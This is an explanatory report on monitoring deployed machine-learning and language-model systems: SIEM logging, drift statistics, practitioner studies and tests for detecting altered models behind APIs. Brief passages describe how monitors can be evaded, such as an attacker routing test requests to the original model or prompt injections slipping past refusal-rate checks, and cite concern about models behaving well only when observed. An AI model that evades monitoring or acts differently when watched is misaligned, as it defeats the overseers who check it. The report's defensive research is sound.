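Other parts leave records that a SIEM handles well. An attacker may begin by downloading a company's published models or datasets. MITRE points out that if the company hosts them itself, it may have some information about who downloaded them. Attackers may also move through a network towards where a company stores its models and training data, which should produce the usual login and connection records.

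### Is the SIEM really at fault?

A security engineer could object that the gap lies in instrumentation, the code that controls what is recorded, and not in SIEMs, which store and search whatever they receive. If the bank wants to monitor fraud scores, it can add the score and the model version to each log line, and the SIEM will index them like any other field. On this view, buying a different monitoring tool would not close the gap.

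A SIEM can take in model-level data when the provider exports it. For example, Elastic sells a SIEM integration for ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of OpenAI's assistant. It collects the requests that users' conversations send to connected applications, along with any results. It also collects prompts, responses and tool calls from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The objection also holds for the altered fraud model in the earlier example. Before loading the model, the server could compute a checksum of the model file, a short number that changes if any part of the file changes. It could then log the checksum, and a simple rule could compare it with the approved value. If someone had altered a few hundred of the model's 16,000 numbers in the file, the rule would catch it at the next load, with no need for statistics or for any knowledge of fraud. (It would not catch someone who changed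 the model in memory after loading, or who poisoned the training data before the bank approved the file.)

A separate program can do much the same for drift by comparing each day's scores with a baseline and sending the SIEM one line when they differ too much. CoSAI takes this approach to suspicious prompts. Separate classifiers examine the text, and their results go to the SIEM, where analysts can compare them with logins and network traffic.

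So the objection is mostly right, and it is misleading to say that a SIEM cannot show what a model does. But adding log fields leaves several problems unsolved.

### Comparing populations and versions

A single fraud score of 0.12 is not suspicious. A monitor has to compare many scores with many earlier ones, and do the same for every quantity it watches. If the bank tests each of the model's 87 features once a day, with a false alarm rate of 1% per test, the chance of at least one false alarm a day is 58%, assuming the features vary independently. To keep the overall rate near 1% a day, each test would need a false alarm rate of about 0.01%, which would make real changes harder to detect. A SIEM may well be able to run the calculations, but somebody who understands the features has to design them.

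The baseline also has to come from the right version of the model. When the bank retrains its model, the scores will probably shift even if nothing is wrong. A monitor that still uses the old baseline will raise an alert, and one that mixes the two versions will have a less precise baseline. Separating them requires a version field, which Microsoft's schema lacks and OCSF only recommends. OpenTelemetry relies on the model's name. In its examples, the requested model is "gpt-4" and the model that responded is "gpt-4-0613". A log that kept only the requested name would combine every version sold under it.

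Collecting a new baseline from live traffic could take weeks, so a bank that retrained its model every month would have little time to use each baseline. The bank could get one much sooner by running last month's payments through the new model before deploying it, but that requires access to the model and to stored inputs, which a log search doesn't provide.

Resetting the baseline when a model is retrained can hide poisoning. If a fraud ring has corrupted the training data, the retrained model still gets a new version number, a valid checksum and a new baseline through the proper procedure. The monitor then treats the corrupted model's behaviour as normal. Running the old and new versions on the same payments would at least show which scores had changed, and a reviewer could examine those payments before approving the release.

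### Storage and privacy

OpenTelemetry gives three reasons for leaving text out by default: storage costs, regulation, and the need to give different people access to operational data and users' data. Storage costs can grow quickly because OpenTelemetry's prompt field holds the whole chat history sent to the model, and many applications resend that history with each call. If an assistant makes 20 calls in one conversation and each adds 500 tokens to the history, the conversation is 10,000 tokens long by the end, but the log holds 500 + 1,000 + … + 10,000, or 105,000 tokens. At about four characters per token, that is 420 kilobytes, while 20 ordinary log lines of 100 bytes each would take up 2 kilobytes. Most SIEM vendors charge by volume, so logging the conversation would cost about 200 times as much as logging those lines.

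Logging only new messages would avoid most of the repetition, but the privacy problem would remain. OpenTelemetry warns that prompts and responses are "likely to contain sensitive information". For example, customers tell a bank's assistant about debts, illnesses and divorces. Sending all of that to the SIEM would expose it to every analyst with search access and to any intruder who got in.

For production systems where volume or privacy is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text elsewhere, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the telemetry. This is sensible, but a SIEM rule can't search text that the SIEM doesn't hold, so most of the benefit for automatic detection is lost. An analyst could follow the reference after something else had raised an alert. A separate scanner could also read the stored text and send its verdicts to the SIEM, but the company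 would then depend on the scanner to find the attack.

The same issue applies to numerical models, though less severely. The fraud model's features are also personal data, because they include where a customer shops and how far that is from home.

### Who can record each signal

Some signals are unavailable to the organisation that wants to monitor them. A single request may involve three parties. The host runs the model on its own machines. The application builder writes the software that assembles the model's inputs and acts on its outputs. The API customer sends requests to a finished service and receives the answers. (An API is an interface through which one program calls another.) The bank has all three roles for its own fraud model, but it is only the application builder for an assistant that runs on another company's model.

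| Signal | Host | Application builder | API customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request metadata (time, account, size, tokens) | For all its customers | For its own application | For its own requests |
| Text or features | Everything the model receives and returns | Everything its application sends and receives | Its own requests and the answers, but not instructions or documents added by the application |
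| Scores and probabilities | All of them | Those the host returns | Those the service returns |
| Feature attributions | Yes, with full access to the model | Estimates from repeated queries | Estimates from repeated queries, if the service returns usable scores |
| Activations | Yes | No | No |
| Weights (the model's parameters) | Yes, including checksums | No | No |

The table shows what each party could record, but contracts or law may allow less. For instance, a host may have promised its customers not to keep their prompts. Openly available models are an exception to the lower rows, because anyone who downloads and runs one becomes its host.

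The first row matters for detecting model extraction spread over many accounts, because only the host has the combined traffic that group tests like Khilar's require. The middle rows matter for detecting hidden changes to a model, because an application builder who suspects a change can send the same test inputs every day and compare the answers, but can't compare the weights.

CoSAI's division of responsibility fits this table poorly. It makes providers responsible for the robustness of the model and the security of the machines it runs on, and makes consumers (application developers and the organisations that use their products) responsible for "incident detection". If someone tampers with a hosted model, the consumer is supposed to detect it but has no access to the model's activations or weights. The provider could help by sending a version identifier or a monitor's score with each answer.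 OpenTelemetry's evaluation event could carry that score into the consumer's SIEM, but the provider would have to be willing to share it and the consumer would need to know what values are normal.

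## What organisations say they monitor

For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft (2020) interviewed 28 organisations about how they protected their machine-learning systems. At each organisation, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, who were sometimes the same person. The researchers called machine-learning environments "illegible to security analysts", because the analysts could not see how the models were operating.

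The paper's introduction says that 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their models. Its findings say 22 of 25, leaving out three government bodies that gave no satisfactory answer. The introduction may have counted those three as lacking tools. The difference is small (89% against 88%), but there are two more important problems. The table behind these figures records answers to a broader question, whether the organisation secures its models at all, and no count supports the word "illegible" in the paper's recommendations.

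Other answers suggest that security staff paid little attention to models. Only five organisations said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One analyst named targeted phishing emails and malware as the main threats and said that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Many analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries already resisted such attacks. Ten organisations said data poisoning would do the most harm, and six said model theft would.

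The sample had no start-ups, and most of the organisations were in the United States or Europe. But 22 of the 28 worked in fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity, which one would expect to be better prepared than average, so the typical company in 2020 was probably no better prepared than they were.

Interviews like these are good evidence of what people do at work and what they think they lack, but they cannot show whether a missing measurement would have helped detect an attack. Testing that requires attacking a model and comparing how often a monitor detects the attack with and without the measurement. If an organisation has never detected an attack on its models, its staff cannot tell an interviewer whether there were no attacks or they missed them all.

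### What model teams record

The people who run a model often see much more of it than security analysts do. In a study published in October 2025, Leest and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 people from six organisations (seven, according to the paper's conclusion) in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Each group described how real incidents came to light, what the team looked at and how it found the cause. The researchers then listed every kind of information the teams recorded systematically.

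| Information | Sessions that mentioned it (of 7) |
|---|---|
| Summaries of predictions, such as the share of positive answers | 6 |
| Summaries of the features fed to the model, such as missing values | 5 |
| Actions taken on the predictions | 4 |
| Outcomes, such as sales or customer satisfaction | 4 |
| Latency, throughput and similar measures of the model service | 3 |
| Maps of how data flows between processing steps | 2 |
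| Feature attributions or activations | None |

The most common entry is the prediction distribution, which ordinary security logs leave out. Some companies therefore already have much of the data needed to notice that a model has changed, stored in the model team's tools. The study does not show whether any of this data reaches a SIEM, because its participants were data scientists, engineers and business staff, with nobody from security.

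The counts may be too low. Leest and colleagues asked open questions instead of reading out a list, so a team could record something and not mention it. Other departments at the same companies may well track latency. The researchers also relied on what people told them and did not check dashboards, alert settings or incident tickets.

Infrastructure metrics sometimes revealed a fault in a model's inputs. One e-commerce team noticed a sharp fall in the number of requests its model was handling and traced it to a feature that was arriving empty. A mistake in the rules that turn scores into decisions is harder to spot this way. A participant from a financial technology company said that such a change is technically valid, so "the system behaves normally, but logically the action wasn't correct."

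### Why alerts go unused

Four of the seven sessions were with teams that Leest and colleagues class as early-stage, meaning they worked mostly by hand and rarely acted on the basic measurements they had. Their main difficulty was interpreting changes in the metrics. One participant said it was easy to see metrics rise and fall, but "they naturally go up or down." Engineers usually had to ask a business analyst whether a shift came from a sales campaign or a broken data feed.

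One team spent two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in the software that collected its source data. The team kept a record of configuration versions, but had nothing to link a new version to a shift in predictions on the same day. A SIEM is good at this kind of correlation, so sending it both records could have shortened the search.

Teams also complained about false alarms. One reduced them by acting only when several measures moved together, for example when a feature had more missing values and the predictions shifted too. The arithmetic is attractive. If two measures each give a false alarm on 5% of days, independently of each other, both will do so on the same day only about once a year. (The real rate would be higher, since events such as Christmas shopping move many measures at once.)

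For security, though, this rule has a serious weakness because it ignores a shift in scores when the inputs stay the same, which is the sign of an altered model. The team designed the rule to find broken data, and it may work well for that.

Many teams also depended on people noticing odd results. One participant said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool." People may notice when a model goes badly wrong, but they are unlikely to notice if an attacker makes the fraud model approve a few hundred extra payments out of 4.2 million.

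### Data that teams cannot get

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) compiled a wider list of obstacles in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers, with a focus on generative AI. They put total attendance at over 250, though the figures for the three workshops (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. They worked from notes, not recordings, and do not say how many people raised each problem, so their list is useful but a poor guide to how common each problem is.

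One gap on the list is the lack of direct visibility into a model's properties, including its training data, components and reasoning. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. A company that rents a model from a provider usually lacks that access too.

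Fragmented logging is a more ordinary problem. A single request to an AI agent may pass through a web server, a document search, a model and several tools, each on a different machine with its own log. Unless every log records the same identifier for the request, an investigator has to piece the sequence together from timestamps.

The shortage of ground-truth labels also came up in the workshops and papers. Sometimes acting on a model's prediction prevents the organisation from getting a label. If the bank blocks a payment, it may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent. Some of the teams that Leest and colleagues interviewed get around this by not acting on the model's predictions for a small share of cases.

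The bank could do the same by letting through a random 1% of the roughly 3,930 payments its model flags each day. Once disputes came in, it would have about 39 labels a day. About 28 of those would be frauds at the current precision, and about 20 if precision fell to 50%. The bank would probably notice the drop within a few days of labels, but it would have to accept those frauds to get them. Regulations or business risks that ruled out this kind of test came up in two of the seven sessions.

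The only barrier that Rao and colleagues list under security alone is detecting deceptive behaviour. A model might behave well when observed and pursue different aims otherwise. They support this entry with published arguments and a workshop participant's question, but cite no account of a deployed model doing this. They do not list data poisoning or model extraction separately. That may reflect who attended the workshop and what they were asked, because security made up a larger share of the literature than of the workshop comments.

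Privacy rules can prevent organisations from keeping the data they would need for monitoring. For *It Comes in Notebooks*, Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners in Europe about turning experimental models into working products. One said that with sensitive client data, "it's fundamental that we don't store any information". Teams that can't store data have to rely on weaker signals, such as user complaints.

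If the rules allow totals, such a team could count how many scores fall into each range every hour and then discard the inputs. The team could detect prediction drift this way, but could not examine the requests that caused it or run them through an earlier version of the model. One interview shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. In their November 2026 review of 94 sources, Naveed and colleagues found that ten reported privacy and data governance as a challenge.

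The interviews by Shome and colleagues also help explain why monitoring often comes late. Data scientists usually develop a model in a notebook, a document that runs code one step at a time and shows the result after each step, so they can spot a strange table or chart immediately and stop. Once the code runs automatically, nobody is looking at those results, and engineers have to build checks to replace that inspection. Shome and colleagues call this postponed work "oversight debt". A company that budgets only for tidying up the code will probably underestimate this work.

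### Unclear responsibility

Organisational problems are among the most common in the literature. Naveed and colleagues found unclear ownership, isolated teams or missing skills in 30 of their 94 sources, almost as many as the 31 that reported trouble tracing a fault to its cause. Only ten sources offered an approach that even partly addressed the organisational problems. By contrast, nine sources reported difficulty measuring drift, and 18 offered help with it. A drift detector is probably easier to publish or sell than a new division of responsibilities.

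One practitioner told Shome and colleagues that developers had kept decisions from the operations team to save time on coordination. A changed database query then introduced errors without stopping the system. The practitioner thought the damage could have come close to millions of euros. The company added automatic alerts afterwards.

A participant in the workshops held by Rao and colleagues did not know where to report "model behavior vs traditional security vulnerabilities". Another said it was unclear what to do once a monitor had found an anomaly. A bank's SOC that received a drift alert would need to know both where to report it and how to respond, since its analysts can disconnect a server but are unlikely to know whether the bank can do without its fraud model for an afternoon.

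The recent studies also contain little information about what SOC analysts see. The listed participants in the practitioner research that Naveed and colleagues reviewed include engineers, managers, business staff, domain experts and quality-assurance staff, but no security analysts. Siva Kumar and colleagues did interview security staff, but six years ago, before most companies used large language models.

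An October 2026 survey sponsored by Splunk, a Cisco company that sells SIEM and monitoring software, points to the same confusion about ownership. In *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*, Palmer (2026) reports that 38% of the 2,050 respondents, all in IT operations or engineering, said their organisation had not clearly decided who was accountable for monitoring AI. The main difficulty for 42% was that the job belonged to another team. Most respondents (85%) thought it important to see when a model invents an answer, but only 58% said their organisation could monitor for this effectively.

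*AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds that the respondents came from ten countries and that about half said their monitoring tools were not built for AI. Splunk profits if customers believe they need better tools, so that last figure deserves some caution. The answers on ownership are easier to believe because they agree with the studies that Naveed and colleagues reviewed. The 58% is a self-assessment, and some of those organisations may be wrong about what they can detect.

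### How much testing the tools have had

Many products and methods claim to fill these gaps. Of the 94 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 present a monitoring approach or tool. They divide as follows:

| Evidence of effectiveness | Sources |
|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 45 |
| Offline or controlled evaluation | 24 |
| Evaluation in live production | 9 |

Of the 45 without an evaluation, 42 come from "gray" literature, here mostly vendors' websites and preprints. Vendors often cite adoption instead. The monitoring company Coralogix, for example, claims that more than 4,000 teams use its product. That is evidence that people find the product useful for something, but it doesn't show the product's true or false positive rate.

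The 45 can't be generalised to all monitoring research, because Naveed and colleagues excluded methods tested only on benchmarks or in simulations unless practitioners had developed or used them. This removed many academic experiments but kept product pages, 39 of which are in the review. A tool with no reported evaluation may still work, and its vendor may have run tests that it never published.

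The tools' coverage is also uneven. No source monitors all five layers of a machine-learning system, from preprocessing to the application, and only eight cover four. Inference gets the most attention. Many sources track shifts in inputs and predictions, fewer track changes in feature attribution, and only two track concept drift.

Even the nine live evaluations provide little evidence about security by themselves. Naveed and colleagues classify them by where the test took place, not by how well the monitor performed or whether anyone attacked the model. All the evaluations they reviewed, live or not, usually measured model accuracy, speed and data quality. A monitor could do well on these measures by catching broken data feeds and still miss a poisoned model.

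## Experiments on shifts in inputs and predictions

Unlike interviews, controlled experiments can test how often a monitor detects a change, because the experimenter changes the data or the model on purpose. Many of these experiments test drift monitors for inputs and predictions.

### How a drift monitor works

A drift monitor compares a recent group of records with an older one and raises an alert if the two differ too much. Its designer has to choose a baseline, a time window, a measure of distance and a threshold.

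The baseline could be fixed (the model's training data) or moving (the last few weeks of live data). A fixed baseline will probably cause alerts every December because of Christmas shopping. A moving baseline adapts to seasonal changes, but also to an attacker who changes behavior gradually. Suppose 2% of payments fall in the fraud model's highest-risk band, and that share grows by 2% a day, to 2.04% the next day and so on. The share would triple in eight weeks while changing little from one day to the next.

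The window is the period that the monitor compares with the baseline. The bank receives about 175,000 payments an hour, so even an hourly window holds plenty of data. A daily window gives steadier figures, but an attack that lasts an hour affects only a twenty-fourth of it.

The distance reduces the difference between the two groups to one number, and the threshold sets how large that number must be to raise an alert. Some thresholds are rules of thumb, while others come from a statistical test, which calculates a p-value, the probability that two groups from the same source would differ at least this much by chance. A team that raises an alert whenever the p-value is below 5% should expect a false alarm in one out of 20 comparisons.

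### The population stability index

Banks commonly monitor credit models with the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides the scores into bands and compares the share of cases in each band now (*pᵢ*) with its share in the baseline (*qᵢ*):

PSI = Σ (*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*) × ln(*pᵢ* / *qᵢ*)

No term can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. Here is the calculation for an invented week at the bank:

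| Risk band | Baseline | This week | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 60% | 0.015 |
| Medium | 20% | 22% | 0.002 |
| High | 8% | 12% | 0.016 |
| Very high | 2% | 6% | 0.044 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.077 |

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) attributes the usual cut-offs to Lewis, who wrote an early introduction to credit scoring. An index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial change. The monitor would therefore raise no alert here, although payments in the highest-risk band have risen from 84,000 to 252,000 a day.

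It would also miss the change an attacker is more likely to want. If someone altered the model so that it scored nearly all the riskiest payments as low risk, the top band might shrink from 2% to 0.1%, but the index would be only 0.06.

Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, points out that the cut-offs have no statistical basis, because the PSI that chance alone produces depends on the number of bands and the amount of data. Ba takes a corrected test from earlier work by Yurdakul and Naranjo. It multiplies PSI by *nm*/(*n* + *m*), where *n* and *m* are the numbers of cases in the two groups. If nothing has changed, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of bands. With four bands, it would then exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time.

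By this test, an index of 0.077 is significant with just over 200 payments in each group. With a full day's payments in each, the test would raise an alert at an index of 0.000004, which is what the bank would get if the top band grew from 2% to 2.03%. The corrected test therefore catches a tripling that the rule of thumb misses, but at that volume it also flags almost any change. The bank needs the test to rule out chance, and it needs to judge separately how large a change matters.

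du Pisanie and colleagues discuss one measure that makes this judgement explicit, the largest relative change in any band. It is 200% in the table and 95% in the attacker's version, and the bank can set its own limit. The drawback is that small bands trigger it easily. A band that normally holds two payments an hour will sometimes hold six.

PSI is infinite if a band is empty in one group. For such data, Ba recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that stays finite. It is also a mistake to multiply PSI by *m* alone unless the baseline is known exactly. In Ba's simulations with two groups of equal size, this mistake raised the false alarm rate from 5% to about 32%.

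### Two other measures of distance

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic needs no bands. For every value *x*, it compares the share of cases at or below *x* in the two groups, and takes the largest gap:

*D* = max |*F*ₚ(*x*) − *F*_q(*x*)|

For the four bands above, *D* is 0.10, all of it from the low band. The tripling in the top band produces a gap of only 0.04, so KS is poor at detecting changes among the few riskiest payments. KS also requires values with a natural order, which merchant types don't have. And because it tests one feature at a time, it can't detect a change in how features combine. For example, if large payments used to come from old devices and now come from new ones, the amounts and the devices may each look normal.

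Like the corrected PSI test, the KS test flags trivial changes in large samples. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of two samples of 100,000 customers in which the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. The p-value is 0.15%, though few lenders would care about such a small change.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all features at once. It starts from a kernel *k*(*x*, *y*), a formula that gives two cases a similarity near 1 if they are close together and near 0 if they are far apart. Then

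MMD² = average *k* within the old group + average *k* within the new group − 2 × average *k* between the groups

If both groups come from the same source, a new case resembles old cases as much as it resembles other new ones, and the result is close to zero. To get a p-value, the analyst shuffles the cases between the groups many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones (a permutation test).

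MMD can detect changes in combinations of features, but it may miss a change in one feature when there are many others. Suppose the fraud model's 87 features are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two random payments then averages 174. If one feature shifts by a full standard deviation, the average squared distance between an old payment and a new one rises only to 175. MMD also takes a lot of computation, because it compares every case with every other.

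### Testing the model's outputs

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) is the standard reference for comparing such methods. The researchers made test sets with known shifts from two collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of everyday objects. Some shifts added noise, rotated the images or removed pictures of one class. Others altered images slightly to fool a classifier. The shifts varied in strength and affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. Each detector received between 10 and 10,000 test images and tested, at a 5% significance level, whether they differed from the original data.

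An image has hundreds or thousands of pixel values, so Rabanser and colleagues tried several ways of reducing it to fewer numbers before testing. In one, they ran an ordinary image classifier and kept only the probabilities it gave to the ten classes. They applied a KS test to each probability and raised an alert if any p-value was below 0.5%, which is 5% divided by the number of tests (a Bonferroni correction). In another method, they trained a classifier to tell old images from new ones and checked whether it did better than guessing.

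| Share of shifts detected | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the classifier's outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | Not run |
| Classifier trained to separate old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Testing the classifier's outputs worked best overall, probably because ten probabilities need far fewer tests than hundreds of pixels and depend on the parts of the image that matter to the classifier. A deployed model produces outputs anyway, so a bank that logs only fraud scores may already have the data to detect changes in its inputs fairly well.

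However, the method needs many affected cases. When a shift affected only 10% of the images, the method detected 25% of shifts with 100 images and 66% with 10,000. A fraud ring that alters the scores of a few hundred payments out of 4.2 million affects less than 0.01% of them. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that anyone can construct a shift in the inputs that leaves the reduced numbers unchanged, and they do not offer their method as a defence against deliberate attacks. All of these experiments changed the inputs and kept the classifier the same, so they do not measure how well the tests detect tampering with a model.

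### Thirty days of false alarms

A monitor that runs every day has many chances to be wrong. Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records with 14 features in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*. Each day's batch came from the same data as the baseline, so every alert was false. PSI, with ten bins per feature and a threshold of 0.2, raised an alert on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on 12 days with batches of 150, and on none with batches of 300.

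Ba's formula explains the worst of these results. With ten bins and a large baseline, chance alone produces an average index of about 9 divided by the batch size. For a batch of 50, that average is 0.18, so at least one of 14 features will almost always exceed 0.2. The bank's total traffic is far too large for this to matter, but it would affect a monitor that watched each small merchant separately.

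Singh then shifted one feature, age, by 5 to 20 years. The KS test detected the largest shift on up to 90% of days, and a classifier trained to separate old records from new ones detected it on up to 46%. MMD with default settings detected almost nothing, which fits the arithmetic above.

The false alarm counts for the other methods deserve less trust. A single test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm on an average of 1.5 days out of 30, but the KS test averaged 0.4 days or fewer, and Singh doesn't explain why. Singh also concludes that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduces false alarms, but the counts in the detailed results are identical with and without it.

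### Estimating accuracy without labels

Drift shows that something has changed, but a bank mostly wants to know whether the model still works. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), an earlier review of 136 papers, found that teams without labels use drift as a substitute for accuracy. A more direct approach is to estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence.

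Suppose the fraud scores are calibrated, meaning that about 30% of payments with a score of 0.3 are fraudulent, and likewise for every other score. If the 3,930 payments the model flags in a day have an average score of 0.71, the bank can expect about 2,790 of them to be fraudulent. A fall in the average would suggest a fall in precision, weeks before any customer disputes a payment.

Garg and colleagues' method estimates accuracy from a model's confidence scores, which don't need to be calibrated. It uses old cases with known answers to find the confidence threshold that the model exceeded as often as it was right. If the model was right in 90% of old cases and its confidence was above 0.8 in 90% of them, the threshold is 0.8. If its confidence is above 0.8 in only 84% of new cases, its estimated accuracy is 84%. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data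 via Feature Attributions Distributions*, also treats uncertainty as a sign of deterioration, and trains a second model to predict the first one's uncertainty and help explain it.

All of these methods fail when the model is confidently wrong. In the earlier example of two weeks that looked identical, precision estimated from the scores would be the same for both, although actual precision was 70% in one and 10% in the other. A model may also be overconfident about inputs unlike anything in its training data.

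Tampering is worse still because it can corrupt the confidence scores. The altered model in the first section approved a payment by giving it a fraud score of 0.12 instead of 0.91. An accuracy estimate based on the altered scores treats that payment as 88% likely to be legitimate. The estimate rises further as the attacker pushes the scores of fraudulent payments closer to zero.

### What to measure in a language model's answers

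The bank's customer-service assistant produces text, not a single score that can be put into bands, so a monitor has to turn each answer into numbers before it can compare one week with another.

Output length is the simplest metric. The monitor counts the tokens in each answer and compares the distributions of these counts, for example with a KS test. A different model or a changed instruction often makes answers longer or shorter, but the test can miss wrong answers because they can be the same length as correct ones.

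The refusal rate is the share of answers in which the assistant declines to help. An assistant that normally refuses 3% of 2,000 requests a day refuses about 60, give or take about 8 by chance. A rise to 5%, or 100 refusals, would stand out on the first day. Ten successful prompt injections would not stand out, because they would remove at most ten refusals. Someone also has to decide what counts as a refusal, because models decline in many different ways.

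Token uncertainty is calculated from the probabilities a language model gives to each possible next token. A monitor can record how improbable the chosen tokens were, or how evenly the model spread its probability over the alternatives. This is the closest equivalent to a fraud model's confidence, and like that confidence, it doesn't reveal errors the model makes with high confidence.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and similar texts have similar embeddings. A monitor can measure how far this week's average embedding has moved from last week's, or apply MMD to the embeddings. Either method should reveal a change of topic or style, but may miss a one-word change, such as adding "not" to "your payment was blocked".

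The last option is to have a second language model judge each answer for correctness, relevance or safety. A judge can respond to meaning in ways that length and embeddings cannot. But if the bank also rents the judge, the provider may change it, and the scores will shift even if the assistant has not changed. Xu's experiments with leaked personal details showed that a judge can also miss evidence that a 20-line program catches.

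Simple features can work well when combined. In *You've Changed* (2025), Dima, Foulds and colleagues compared the distributions of linguistic and psychological features in generated text and could distinguish five OpenAI models and Meta's Llama 3 70B from one another. But detecting a small change to one model is harder than telling different models apart. Most of these metrics have had little published testing. In a 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues found that the evidence on monitoring generative AI consists mainly of vendors' claims and other informal sources.

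### Detecting a changed model behind an API

Researchers have tested output metrics much more thoroughly for detecting when a provider changes the model behind an API without saying so. Here an experimenter can alter a model by a known amount and check whether the test detects the change.

If a model always gives the same input the same score, the simplest test is to replay stored inputs and check whether any scores have changed. The bank could do this with its fraud model. It would need to replay about 30,000 payments to have a 95% chance of finding an alteration that affects one payment in 10,000, by the same arithmetic that Srivastava uses for rare triggers.

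Language models are harder to test this way because their answers vary. Even log-probabilities fluctuate between identical requests, depending on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing. To handle this variation, the test in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* sends the letter "x" ten times before and ten times after a possible change, asks for one token each time, and averages the log-probability of each token that appears in the replies. It then calculates the mean difference between the two sets of averages and runs a permutation test.

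The experiment behind it used 290 altered versions of five open models. Some had a little extra training, and others had random noise added to their weights or some weights removed. The measure of success was the AUC, the chance that the test scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one (50% is guessing). The yearly cost in the table assumes hourly checks at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

| Test | AUC | Cost per year |
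|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 91.5% | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 87.8% | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing, which compares longer answers | 67.0% | $146 |

The test could detect when a model had been trained on just one additional example. It outperformed the algebra questions only by an amount within the margin of error, but it costs about 2,400 times less. The main limitation is access, since only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, returned log-probabilities.

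*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that detects changes nearly as well from text alone. It sets the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so the model should always choose its most likely token. For a few prompts, though, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the reply varies between them. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

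To find these prompts, the test sends many short inputs three times each and keeps those that get differing replies. It then regularly samples five of them, three times each. If an unchanged model is equally likely to give either of two replies to each prompt, it will give three identical replies to one prompt a quarter of the time, but to all five only about once in 1,000 checks. The test reached an AUC of 90% at $2.20 a year, while Model Equality Testing reached 61% at the same cost and 88% at $67.

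Chauvin and colleagues also ran the test on 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matches the public changelog of Together AI, a provider that had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. None of the 37 suspected changes found with log-probabilities had confirmation this strong. Nobody knows how many changes the test missed, and it could not run on 40 of the 93 endpoints in the original group because they had no suitable prompts.

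A provider could also replace the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL*, a 2026 paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, studies this case for openly available models. But honest providers also differ in the temperature they choose, the hidden instructions they add and whether they penalise repetition. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) warns that these differences can cause false positives in tests for replaced models.

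*API-TAIL* (2026) runs its own copy of the advertised model and scores each answer by how unlikely it is under that copy. Honest settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the test first adjusts the temperature to remove any overall shift. It then counts the answers whose scores are still more than three standard deviations too high. The alert threshold is the highest count that the real model normally produces under any of the 16 to 19 honest configurations tested.

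When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the test caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 endpoints that appeared to be honest. Two earlier tests, Model Equality Testing and one from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), caught nothing in the main comparison once they had to allow for the same honest variation. The second ranks each reply among many from a trusted copy and checks that the ranks are evenly spread. *API-TAIL* used its own adaptations of both tests, so their original designers might have got better results.

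The new test also failed under some conditions. With ordinary user settings, it never detected an older release of Alibaba's Qwen served from Alibaba's own platform, even with 400 requests. When another provider served the same release, the test detected it 69% of the time with 200 requests.

Complete replacement of a model is easier to catch. *KBF* (2026) uses factual questions that the advertised model answers consistently, including some that a cheaper model answers differently. It detected all 155 substitutions in its experiment and raised no false alarms in 16 control tests. With so few control tests, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 17%.

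These tests may reveal a backdoor without the security team having to find its trigger, because extra training usually changes weights throughout a model and so shifts unrelated answers slightly too. But the tests can't distinguish a backdoor from a routine update or new hardware. An attacker who controls the server could also recognise the test requests and send them to the original model, a risk that the log-probability and rank-based papers both acknowledge.

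### Is most drift harmless?

Critics of drift monitoring argue that data change all the time and that most changes do no damage. Rabanser and colleagues provide two examples. In one, they trained a classifier on photographs of objects from one side and tested it on photographs from the other. The detectors correctly reported a shift, but the classifier was just as accurate. In the other, they compared the official training and test sets of the handwritten digits, which researchers had long treated as interchangeable, and found a highly significant difference, with the sixes in the training set leaning slightly further to the right.

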